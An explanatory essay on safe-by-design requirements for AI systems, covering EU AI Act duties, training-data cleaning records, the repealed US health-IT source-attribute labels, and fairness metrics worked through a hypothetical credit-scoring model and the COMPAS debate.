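# Safe-by-design requirements for AI: what explanations, uncertainty estimates, data records and bias tests can guarantee to users

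## What "safe by design" asks of an AI system, and three kinds of guarantee

Safe by design is an engineering approach in which developers specify a product's safety properties and build them in before release, instead of adding protection after harm appears. For artificial intelligence (AI), the term now commonly covers four requirements. The system should explain its outputs and report how uncertain they are. Its developer should document the data behind it, including how staff cleaned it, and test the system for bias against groups of people. These requirements often appear together but give different kinds of assurance. A data record shows that somebody did certain work, and an accuracy test shows how often the system errs, but a person usually wants to know whether the system's answer about them is correct.

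### Origins in safety engineering

The idea has a long history in the chemical industry. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough in England after a poorly engineered bypass pipe failed and released cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, point out that the same broken pipe would have done much less damage in a plant that held less flammable material, kept the liquid below its normal boiling point or had its control room further away. Each of these measures removes part of the hazard or moves people away from it, rather than adding a safety device. Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the chemical company ICI, argued for this approach in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz wanted engineers to eliminate hazards where they could and to rely less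 on safety systems and procedures.

ISO (2003), the international standards organisation, applied the same idea in a machinery standard that ranks inherently safe design first, ahead of guards and instructions. It reasoned that a property of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas guards fail, people bypass them, and users ignore instructions.

The European Union's AI Act follows this order for the systems it classes as high-risk. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a bank or hospital, which uses the system in its own work. Under Article 9(5), the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

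The four AI requirements don't all fit Kletz's idea equally well. Cleaning the data or correcting a bias changes the product. An explanation or an uncertainty figure gives people information without changing the model, so it is closer to the instructions at the bottom of the machinery ranking.

### Systems that learn from data

Engineers can build a safety property into a system only after someone has written it down, and aircraft certification depends on this. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that conventional methods presuppose a designer who can explain the whole design. With machine learning, no designer can do this, because engineers choose only the general form of a model and a procedure that sets its internal numbers to fit a body of examples. Nobody chooses the detailed rules that result, so nobody can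 justify them line by line. Even so, the latest aircraft collision-avoidance standard uses risk models from machine learning in place of an algorithm that engineers had designed scenario by scenario.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a car's automatic emergency brake. Suppose engineers can identify a set S of safe states, covering the car and its surroundings. The brake EB is safe if, starting from any state in S, it always leaves the car in a state in S, or EB(S) ⊆ S. For a learning system on a public road, it is hard both to identify S and to ensure that the brake keeps the car within it. The road is an "open context", meaning that no one can specify the right behaviour for every set of conditions, and the conditions change after release. The car's information about its situation also comes from imperfect sensors and a trained network that may react unpredictably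 to unfamiliar inputs. Yet according to the paper, current certification regimes require a correct and complete specification before operation begins. The paper calls the difference between the function people intend and the function they manage to specify a "semantic gap".

Lending also has a semantic gap. A lender wants to turn down people who will not repay, but no one can write a rule that identifies them, so the developer has the system find applicants who resemble past borrowers who did not repay. A system can do this substitute task very well and still refuse many people who would have repaid.

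AI systems are also tested differently from conventional software. If a sorting program puts one list in the wrong order, it has a bug. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* that testers measure an AI system's accuracy as the proportion of its decisions that are correct, and do not require every decision to be correct. An AI system can therefore give a wrong answer and still fully meet its specification.

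Aviation regulators have responded partly by narrowing what they will accept. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after design, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would rule out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Freezing a model lets engineers test the same version that will be used in flight, but the conditions it operates in can still change.

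### A refused loan

A lender, for example, might buy a model that flags applicants likely to default, that is, to stop repaying. The software company that built the model is the provider, and the lender is the deployer. (A lender that develops its own model is both.) The loan officer who reads the output is the end user, and the applicant is the affected person. Neither necessarily has technical training. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, and states that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.

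A few terms describe how such a model works:

- **Training data** are the records of past loans, with their outcomes, to which the developer fits the model.
- **Test data** are separate records that the developer holds back, in order to measure how the model performs on cases that played no part in the fitting.
- The **model score** is the number the model computes for each applicant, here an estimated probability of default.
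- The **threshold** is the score at which the lender starts to refuse. The lender chooses it, usually by weighing the cost of a bad loan against the profit lost on a good one.
- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases used for training or testing and the cases the model meets in use, as when a lender trains a model in good years and relies on it in a recession.

For example, suppose the test data hold 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default, and the lender sets the threshold at 20%. The model flags 1,500 borrowers, of whom 600 defaulted and 900 repaid, and misses the other 400 defaulters. It is right about 8,700 of the 10,000 loans, so its accuracy is 87%, lower than the 90% a model that flagged nobody would score. Of the people it flagged, 60% repaid their loans.

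An applicant receives a score of 31%, and the lender refuses her. She wants to know whether the refusal was right, whether it was fair, and whether she can reverse it. The refusal was right in the sense that the lender applied its threshold correctly. But if the score is accurate as a frequency, about 69 of every 100 applicants with that score would have repaid, and she was more likely than not to be one of them. Refusing her can make business sense even if she would have repaid.

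### Process, population and case guarantees

Car brakes offer a comparison. A factory's inspection records show that workers pressure-tested every brake. The manufacturer also knows from experience that fewer than one brake in 10,000 fails in its first year, but a driver approaching a red light depends on one particular brake.

The inspection record gives a *process guarantee*, an assurance that someone carried out a stated step. The failure rate gives a *population guarantee*, an assurance that errors stay within a bound across many cases, under stated assumptions. The driver would like a *case guarantee*, an assurance that one item or output is as it should be. The failure rate can be high even when the inspection record is complete, if inspectors test for the wrong fault. A rate of one in 10,000 still allows ten bad brakes in a batch of 100,000 and does not identify the cars that have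 them.

For the lender's model, a process guarantee might be a signed record that the provider removed duplicate loans from the data and ran a bias test. A population guarantee might be that the model errs on no more than 15% of applicants, provided that future applicants resemble those in the test data. A recession can break that condition even if the model stays the same. The process guarantee would still hold, because it covers only what the provider did and not how the loans turn out. A case guarantee would have to establish whether this applicant would have defaulted if given the loan.

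Nobody can test a refused loan the way a mechanic tests a single brake on a bench, because the lender never pays out the money and so never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. For the same reason, the lender's records hold repayment histories only for people it accepted. Some facts about a single case can still be checked, such as whether the income on file is really the applicant's and whether the officer applied the right threshold. These checks can reveal that an application was mishandled, but they cannot confirm the prediction about repayment.

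### What the EU AI Act requires

The four requirements correspond most closely to Articles 10, 13, 15 and 86 of the AI Act. The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the wording of Article 10 but not of the other three. For uses such as credit scoring, it also postponed the duties in Articles 10, 13 and 15 to December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the amended text.

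Article 10 deals with both data records and bias. The provider must follow data governance practices that cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. It must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those it finds. Most of this is a process guarantee. The article goes further by requiring the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. But this standard applies to the data, not the decisions, and Article 10 sets no limit on how far results may differ between groups.

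Testing whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The old Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The 2026 change moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems outside the high-risk class. The conditions include showing that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and deleting the sensitive data afterwards. Our lender may therefore test the model it bought, but Article 4a does not require it to.

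Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and obliges the provider to declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. Both requirements are framed in terms of population guarantees, and neither article sets a figure or requires an uncertainty estimate for each output. With the invented figures above, a provider could truthfully declare 87% accuracy, and the lender would not learn from this that most of the people it refuses would have repaid.

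Article 13 could fill some of that gap. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which seem to include many kinds of distribution shift. They must also cover performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", and the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not plainly require every high-risk system to explain every output.

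The information under Articles 13 and 15 goes to the deployer. Evidence of compliance with Article 10 goes into technical documentation for public authorities and accredited assessors. The refused applicant receives neither. Like anyone else, she may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to suspect a breach, but only Article 86 gives her a direct claim to information.

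Article 86 gives her a right against the lender, not against the company that built the model. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch programme on algorithms in society, argue that this may limit the right's practical effect, because the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent one. Enforcement also looks weak, because the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover cover breaches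 of listed articles, and Article 86 is not among them. Penalties for withholding an explanation therefore depend largely on national rules.

Of the four articles, only Article 86 is about a single case, and it grants a right to reasons. A lender could comply by explaining a mistaken refusal clearly and truthfully. The text does not require the lender to name a change that would have led to a different answer. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, takes the more demanding view that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To provide such an explanation, the lender needs an account of what the model actually computed about the applicant, and must get it from a system that another company built.

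## Records of how training data were collected and cleaned

The refused applicant's score depends on the past loans the model learned from. Raw loan files are rarely ready, so the developer's staff clean them first, and in doing so they decide which borrowers' loans will influence the model. A written record of this work is the simplest kind of process guarantee, and a good record also includes the reasons for each choice.

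### Cleaning, step by step

If the software company got its loan files from several banks, it would typically clean them in five steps, although teams change the order of the steps and often return to earlier ones.

Staff begin by removing duplicates. Two banks may have reported the same loan, and a borrower who appears twice counts twice when the developer fits the model. It is worse if one copy lands in the training data and the other in the test data, because the developer tests the model on a case used to train it, and the measured accuracy comes out too high. Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies require a matching rule, such as the same birth date and loan amount, and a loose rule will merge the records of different people.

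Staff can handle missing values by deleting the incomplete rows, filling each gap with an estimate such as the median income (a technique called imputation), or adding a marker so that the model can use the fact that the income is unknown.

Outliers are values far from the rest. For example, a yearly income of €4 million may be a typing error or may belong to a very rich borrower. A common automatic rule removes everything more than three standard deviations from the average, so it removes people with unusual but genuine finances along with the mistakes.

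The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict, here whether the borrower defaulted. One bank may count a loan as defaulted after 90 days without payment and another after 180. Staff have to choose one definition and relabel the loans that don't fit it.

Finally, the developer filters out whole categories, such as business loans or loans from before 2015. These exclusions determine which population the training data represent, and therefore which later applicants will count as a distribution shift.

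A useful record would let another engineer repeat each step and see whom it affected.

| Step | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | The matching rule, the number of rows removed, and a check for copies shared between training and test data |
| Missing values | The number of gaps in each field and each group, the suspected reason, the treatment and the grounds for choosing it |
| Outliers | The cut-off, the values removed, and how many of them staff compared with a source document |
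| Labels | The definition of the outcome, the instructions to labellers, how often they disagreed, and both old and new labels |
| Filters | Each exclusion with its reason, and the group counts before and after |
| Every step | The date, the person responsible, the software version, and a hash of the file before and after |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so it ties the record to one exact version of the data.

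Group counts matter because deleting incomplete records can remove a larger share of one group than of others. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training records, of which 200 come from group B, a minority. Income is missing from 100 records, including 60 from group B, and the developer deletes all 100. Group B loses 30% of its records, while everyone else loses 5% (40 of 800). Group B's share of the data falls from 20% to 15.6% (140 of 900). Its remaining records may also be unrepresentative. If income is missing mainly for self-employed people, the model now learns about group B almost entirely from employees.

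An entry such as "deleted 100 rows with missing income, 900 remain" could be accurate even if the deletion was harmful. Readers couldn't see the problem without counts by group. To make those counts, the developer has to know who belongs to group B, which for ethnicity means meeting the conditions of Article 4a. Imputing the missing incomes isn't automatically safer. If group B earns less on average and the developer fills the gaps with the overall median, the data will overstate the incomes of many of those 60 borrowers, and their defaults will look like those of better-paid people.

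### Experiments on cleaning

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2023) tested how often cleaning does this kind of damage. They ran common tools that flag missing values, outliers and probable label errors on five research datasets containing people's sex, race or age, and measured how automatic repairs changed the resulting models in more than 26,000 model evaluations. Some specific problems, such as missing values, were more frequent in historically disadvantaged groups, as in the example above, but poor data quality in general was not tied to group membership. In most cases, cleaning made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness (the next section covers how researchers measure fairness). When it did, it was more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it.

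This does not show that cleaning is usually harmful, since the repairs were generic and the risk was greatest where nobody had chosen the technique with care. But cleaning can affect a model's results, so developers still need to check its effects. Khan, Herasymuk, Protsiv and colleagues (2024) followed up on missing data in *Still More Shades of Null*, using more than 20,000 training pipelines, and found no single best way to fill gaps. The results depended on why the values were missing and on the type of model, so there is good reason to record the suspected cause of the gaps as well as the method used to fill them.

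Errors in the test data distort the accuracy figure itself. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and paid online workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged examples were mislabeled. The team estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, long the main benchmark for image recognition. The true rates could be higher because the workers did not review examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

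The invented lender's model matched the labels on 8,700 of 10,000 test loans. If 3% of the labels were wrong, that would be 300 loans. The model's real accuracy would be 84% if all 300 were loans it seemed to get right, and 90% if they were all loans it seemed to get wrong. The declared 87% is a population guarantee only to the extent that the test labels are correct.

### Datasheets and the standards that followed

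Until the late 2010s, people who published datasets for machine learning had no common format for describing them. Gebru, Morgenstern, Vecchione and colleagues proposed one in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a list of questions about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions on cleaning include whether the dataset's creators kept the raw data and whether the cleaning software is available. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because part of the purpose was to make the creators think about their choices.

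A datasheet describes a finished dataset. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) wanted developers to write down their reasons earlier, while still designing the system. They posed eight design questions, such as what would be a good example of the desired behaviour and which features of the examples are relevant. In their illustration, a developer building an image classifier adds mirrored copies of the training photographs and notes the assumption that flipping a picture doesn't change the object's category. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a dog. A developer who reused the method for road signs could see from the note that the assumption no longer holds, since a flipped arrow points the wrong way.

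Standards bodies have since turned similar ideas into formal documents. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for machine learning, has separate parts on quality measures, quality management, the process for preparing and labelling data, and oversight by an organisation's leadership. Some of the measures are familiar, such as accuracy and completeness, while others matter specifically for learning systems, such as balance and representativeness. The series has no universal pass mark, so an organisation has to set targets that suit its purpose.

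The draft European standard prEN 18284 is meant to support Article 10 of the AI Act. It was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Davenport (2025), who convenes the working group writing the standard, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version covers a dataset from planning to retirement. It treats raw data and annotations separately, and addresses deliberate poisoning (planting bad examples) and bias removal for each. It also covers the "semantic independence" of test data, which seems to mean that a test case should not be a reworded version of a training case.

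The working group left out the Act's conditions for using sensitive data to find bias. Davenport explained that the committee lacked precedents and expertise, and asked how anyone would standardise phrases like "strictly necessary". Developers therefore have no agreed method for deciding when they may collect the sensitive data they need to see that group B is shrinking.

### Why nobody can certify data as free of errors

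Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and a stricter requirement would hardly be workable. To certify a dataset as error-free, someone would have to compare every value with the truth. This is feasible for some values, such as whether a payment arrived, which a bank statement shows. For others, such as whether a comment is abusive or a scan shows early disease, the only check may be another person's judgement. Even the corrected labels in the study by Northcutt and colleagues rest on the opinion of the workers who reviewed them.

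Where source documents exist, an auditor can estimate the error rate of the whole dataset by checking a random sample of records against them, though this can't certify that every record is correct. If the auditor checks 500 records and finds 10 errors, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between about 1% and 4%. If the auditor finds none, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. In both cases, the auditor still doesn't know which of the unchecked records are wrong.

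Much training data also comes from third parties. The software company can record what a credit bureau delivered and check it for contradictions, but it cannot see how the bureau matched people to debts. It can therefore vouch only for its own cleaning and has to trust the bureau's earlier work.

Accurate data can also measure the wrong thing. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a tool that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for intensive care programmes. The tool used the cost of patients' healthcare as a stand-in for their medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care tended to cost less, and the tool systematically underestimated how ill they were. Accurate cost figures would not have prevented this error.

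The text used to train language models raises all of these problems, and there is too much of it to check by hand. Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The English version of C4 holds about 365 million documents. One of its filters removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The filter discarded about 42% of the documents that an automatic classifier assigned to African American English, compared with about 6% of those it assigned to White-aligned English. Few readers would have guessed this effect from an accurate one-line description of the filter.

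A record of training data covers only part of the information that generative and agentic AI systems now use. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) list seven states of information, including collected, retrieved, generated, remembered and acted upon, and argue that traditional data governance deals only with collected information. If an AI agent retrieves a faulty document while it works, even a flawless record of its training data will not help anyone find the fault. Darapaneni et al. propose an auditable chain from the source data to the action taken.

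### What a good record makes possible

The C4 study also shows why keeping records is useful. The researchers could measure the filter's effect because they knew which filter had been used and could examine the text it had removed. Similarly, if the lender's cleaning steps are documented, an engineer who finds that the model performs badly for group B can identify the step that removed 30% of that group's records.

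Enni and Assent add that a written plan makes it possible to distinguish mistakes in the design from mistakes in carrying it out. If deleting incomplete rows turns out to be a mistake, for example, the plan shows whether the code has a bug or the developers chose to delete them. They compare this to preregistration, in which scientists publish what they expect before running an experiment. Stating an expectation lets others test it. Many developers assumed, for instance, that image-recognition networks learn increasingly complex shapes, until experiments showed that networks trained on ImageNet relied heavily on texture.

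Records also help settle who is responsible. If the bank delivered files with missing incomes and the software company chose to delete those files, a dated entry with a name on it shows that the company made that decision.

All this depends on the record being true, and providers normally write their own. The strongest check is to rerun the cleaning software on the saved raw data and compare the hashes. If they match, the auditor knows that the stated steps produced the file. But keeping the raw data will often conflict with privacy rules. Once a developer has deleted the ethnicity data, as Article 4a requires, nobody can repeat the count by group, and the totals written down at the time may be the only evidence left.

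### The US rule on source attributes

Records are of little use if nobody reads them, and the United States has recently had a public argument about this. ONC, the office in the US health department that certifies software for electronic health records, finalised a rule known as HTI-1 in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says the rule contained the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation,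 and how the developer would maintain it. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so the rule reached most of the market.

ONC at first promoted the labels, and its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, under a new administration, ONC proposed abolishing them. It argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for such information, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It had earlier predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models, but now said it had found no sign of such benefits.

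Some people may have looked at the labels, despite the lack of public evidence. The labels had been available for less than a year, and hospitals seldom publish how often their staff open a particular screen. The complaint about clinicians' time came from software developers, who had an interest in dropping the work.

The evidence on the other side is also indirect. The California Department of Justice, which opposed the proposal, had been asking hospitals about such tools since 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was unbiased and knew little about the data behind it. The department also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. This shows that hospitals wanted information, but the inquiry began before the labels existed, and it is easy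 to call transparency important in a survey. Nobody seems to have published data on how often clinicians used the labels. The evidence suggests to me that they rarely did, at least during patient care.

ONC issued the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14. It still removed the source attributes, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed this. The text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), presents the changes as a way to lighten the burden on developers and increase competition. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that developers will also no longer have to review and update their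 risk management practices for these tools as a condition of certification. The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026.

Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams could ask for the label before a tool is put into use, and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. This view of what such records are for is more convincing, because a purchasing committee can refuse to buy a tool, while a nurse can do little with the history of its training set.

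Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have neither the bargaining power to get it nor the staff to assess it. Federal anti-discrimination law still requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, even though the certification programme will no longer require vendors to tell them what goes into a tool.

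## Bias tests and the limits of what they measure

A credit model can disadvantage a group even if race and sex are not among its inputs, because other inputs, such as a postcode or a career break, often vary with group membership. Rather than relying on its list of inputs, testers therefore run the model on test data, count its right and wrong answers separately for each group, and compare the counts. This gives at best a guarantee about a population, and its meaning depends on which counts the testers compare.

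### The main measures

Suppose the software company tests its credit model on two groups of 1,000 past borrowers. In group A, 20% defaulted, and in group B, 40% did. A flag again means the lender would refuse the loan. Every borrower falls into one of four classes, and the usual measures are fractions calculated from the number of borrowers in each class.

| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
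| Defaulters flagged (true positives) | TP | 120 | 240 |
| Good payers flagged (false positives) | FP | 80 | 160 |
| Defaulters missed (false negatives) | FN | 80 | 160 |
| Good payers approved (true negatives) | TN | 720 | 440 |
| Selection rate (share approved) | (TN + FN) / all | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
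| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 26.7% |

The *selection-rate ratio* is the lower group approval rate divided by the higher one, here 600/800 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure harms the group with the lower rate. New York City's audit law for hiring tools uses the same ratio but sets no minimum.

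The ratio is easy to compute because it needs no information about who repaid, but this also lets a lender meet the threshold in useless ways. The lender could reach 0.8 by approving 40 more people in group B, even if the model had correctly predicted that all 40 would default. It could also reach 0.8 by refusing 50 more people in group A, without approving anyone new. When refusals are rare, the ratio stays close to 1 even if refusal rates differ greatly between groups. If a lender refuses 2% of one group and 8% of another, the second group's members are four times as likely to be refused, yet the approval ratio is 92/98, or 0.94.

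The other three measures take repayment into account. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters the model catches, and the predictive value is the share of flagged people who default. Both are equal across the two groups, so the company could truthfully report that a flag means the same thing in either group. The false positive rate is the share of good payers the model flags. A good payer in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

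### Why the measures conflict

This disagreement became famous through COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. At any cutoff of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, about the same share of black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended. The error rates differed between the groups, including at the cutoff of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

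Chouldechova traced the conflict to an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction. We can derive it by counting. The group's *base rate*, p, is the share of its N members who default.

- The group has pN defaulters, and the model flags TPR × pN of them.
- If a share PPV of all flags is right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every right one.
- The false flags therefore number TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV, and they fall on (1 − p)N good payers.

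Dividing the false flags by the good payers gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 26.7% for group B. Only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, whatever the model.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, these base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

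Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people given a score of 30% default; good payers have the same average score in both groups; and defaulters have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

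The proof starts from calibration, which means that the scores in a group add up to the number of defaulters in it. Let p be the group's default rate, x the average score of good payers and y the average score of defaulters. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The right-hand side is 0.25 for group A and 0.667 for group B, but the left-hand side must be the same for both because x and y are supposed to be equal across groups. Both requirements can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means every good payer scores 0 and every defaulter scores 100%.

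A model can be calibrated for two groups without having equal predictive value for them. Suppose each score matches the actual chance of default in both groups, so a score of 31% means a 31% chance. If most flagged people in group A score 31%, just above the threshold, and many in group B score 80%, a larger share of the people flagged in group B will default.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

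Both results apply only when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. Most real uses meet both conditions, but the theorems rule out only exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum, Drushchak and colleagues (2023) found many models on five real datasets whose false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value all differ only slightly between groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

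The identity shows when this is likely. If the credit model caught 90% of defaulters and 90% of its flags were right, the false positive rates would be 2.5% for group A and 6.7% for group B. The gap would shrink from almost 17 percentage points to about 4, and a tester with a tolerance of 5 points would pass the model. However, the model would still refuse good payers in group B 2.67 times as often as those in group A, as before, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. The reply is strongest where the model is accurate or the groups have similar base rates. It helps less in lending, where default is hard to predict and groups may differ widely in income.

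The lender could also use a higher threshold for group B. Suppose this cut the false flags in that group from 160 to 60 and the correct ones from 240 to 140. The false positive rate would then be 10% in both groups and the approval ratio a perfect 1. But the model would catch only 35% of defaulters in group B, compared with 60% in group A, and its flags would be right 70% of the time instead of 60%. The lender would also approve 100 more people who go on to default. Such a policy may itself be unlawful discrimination, since two applicants with the same score could get different decisions because of their group.

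Choosing a fairness measure means deciding which mistakes matter most. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and shows that the harm depends on how the score is used. If a court sentenced everyone rated high risk to three years in prison and everyone else to one year, people in group B who would not have reoffended would serve four months longer on average than their counterparts in group A, given the two groups' false positive rates (24 months × 16.7%). For a penalty like this, or a refused loan, I think the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because it measures how often people suffer for something they would not have done.

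When a high risk score brings help, the people wronged are those who need help but score too low. Some probation services, for example, use risk scores to decide who gets support. Even well-calibrated scores can put a group at a disadvantage here. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. If a hospital offers extra care only to patients with very high scores, few members of such a group will qualify, even if some of them are very ill.

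### Small and combined groups

All these rates are estimates from a sample. For a rate r measured on n people, the usual 95% interval is roughly r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With 50 people in a group and an approval rate of 60%, this gives 60% plus or minus 14 points, a range of 46% to 74%. If the lender approves 75% of a much larger comparison group, the measured ratio is exactly 0.8, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. This result is consistent with both a serious disadvantage and almost none. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the tester would need about 1,000 people in the smaller group.

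Error rates are even harder to estimate because each is calculated from only part of the group. If 30 of the 50 repaid and the model flagged 8 of those 30, the false positive rate is 27%, plus or minus 16 points.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller, but testing one characteristic at a time can miss disparities between the combined groups. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves 80 majority men, 60 majority women, 60 minority men and 80 minority women. Men and women each have an approval rate of 70%, as do the majority and the minority, so both tests give a ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. Across the four combined groups, the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest is 0.75.

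A test set of 10,000 loans can include very few people from a specific group. If 5% of the borrowers belong to a minority, half of those are women and a tenth of those women are over 60, the set includes only 25 minority women over 60. Testing many such groups also produces false alarms. Among 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level, about one will look significant even when the model treats everyone alike. A company that reports "no significant difference" may have found equal treatment or may have tested too few people to detect a difference. A bias report therefore needs group sizes and confidence intervals as well as ratios.

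### Finding out who belongs to which group

Testers often don't know who belongs to which group, because the lender never asked. This information is useful for testing even when the model doesn't use it. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of an international specification called TS 12791, gives the example of a credit model whose developers exclude gender and related variables, such as first names, from training. They can still collect gender and store it alongside the data to test for bias. Testers can instead guess group membership from surnames or addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and can hide a real difference.

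In the EU, sex and age are ordinary personal data, but testers need the permission in Article 4a to process data on ethnicity, religion or health. Besides the conditions already described, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), strict and documented access control, and a written record of why the processing was strictly necessary.

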